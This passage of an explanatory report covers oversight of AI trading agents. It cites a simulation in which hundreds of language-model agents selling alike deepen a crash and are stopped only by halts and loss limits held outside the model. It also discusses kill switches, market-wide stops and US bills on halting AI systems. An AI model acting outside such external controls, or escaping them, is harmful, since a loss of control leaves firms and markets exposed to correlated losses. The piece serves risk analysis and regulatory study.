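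Reviewers may also lose their skills after long periods without practice. The final FSB guidance lists the loss of staff skills among the risks of AI, according to DIGIT. A trader who has not bought power by hand for a year may not recognise an odd price and will be slower to take over when the agent stops. The supplier could have its traders work without the agent one day a month.

### When many agents act alike

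The supplier can stop its own agent but not anyone else's. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated what could happen when hundreds of agents react in the same way. They recorded how three language models traded a single shareholding in different situations, then built a market of up to several hundred agents that followed the same trading patterns.

In one scenario, the market was already in a crash about the size of the 2010 US flash crash. With 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell, the drop deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. In another, one false news report made the agents sell everything, and 400 of them crashed the market in every run. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks never started in the 300 runs of the news scenario. Automatic halts that do not wait for the language model, combined with hard loss limits outside it, removed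 both effects.

The limits outside the AI worked, as FMSB would expect, but a safeguard that exchanges already have did not, which fits Breeden's concern. One firm with such limits would have changed little if hundreds of others had lacked them. The researchers also reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found no description of a halt that bypasses the language model. None of the seven designs with public code enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model.

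The likelihood of such a crash in a real market depends on how many agents trade and how much money they control. FMSB considers the danger to the whole market limited for now, because AI in trading is not autonomous enough and people can intervene. This reasoning fits wholesale trading firms better than retail brokers. According to Wang and Saxena, the US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026, although many of these accounts may be small.

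There is already evidence that different agents think alike. The same paper cites a study in which ten forecasters in a prediction market, all of them language models, were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair of forecasters has the same correlation ρ, then n of them are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten forecasters worth 1.4 imply a correlation of about 0.68, and at that correlation even 100 would be worth less than 1.5. Another study cited there found that more capable models acted more alike. Better models may therefore make each firm's trading safer and still make a shared mistake more likely.

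If a switch for the whole market stopped all trading, it would also interrupt firms halfway through a hedge, such as the supplier buying power for its factory customer. If it stopped only AI agents, the exchange would need to know which orders came from them. RTS 6 requires investment firms to know which algorithm sent each order, but it has no category for software built on language models. FMSB doubts that rigid distinctions between AI and other techniques would last. Many trading systems would also be hard to classify, such as one in which a language model reads the news and ordinary code places the orders.

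Rules requiring every firm to have its own automatic halt would avoid the classification problem, but they would work less well against agents that each stay within their limits while together moving the price too far. Regulators are still studying that case. Breeden said the Bank of England was working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements' innovation hub on simulations to find out which features of agents cause them to follow one another.

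The industry group GFMA wants regulators to treat dependence on a few AI providers as a risk to the system, too large for single firms to manage, and not as each firm's responsibility. It also points to IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, which published an AI supervisory toolkit in May 2026 and planned to look next at how firms handle governance, disclosure, recordkeeping and reporting for AI. Better records could help supervisors see which firms use the same model before a crash happens, though they would not stop one.

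### US proposals on shutdown

The US banking agencies' guidance on model risk does not cover AI agents, and some members of Congress want stronger rules. Wang and Saxena report that in June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about correlated decisions and herding by AI trading agents. They also cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

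The July 2026 bill that would require developers to keep the ability to halt their most powerful AI systems had not become law by early December. Three broader proposals that would let the government block dangerous AI models had not become law either. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the newsletter Transformer, describes all three. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, was still a discussion draft.

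Even if the July bill passed, it would not give the supplier its own stop button, because it concerns model developers and not the firms that use their models. If a developer halted a model, it would also affect every firm whose agent ran on that model at once, and many of them might have to close positions in the same market on the same afternoon.
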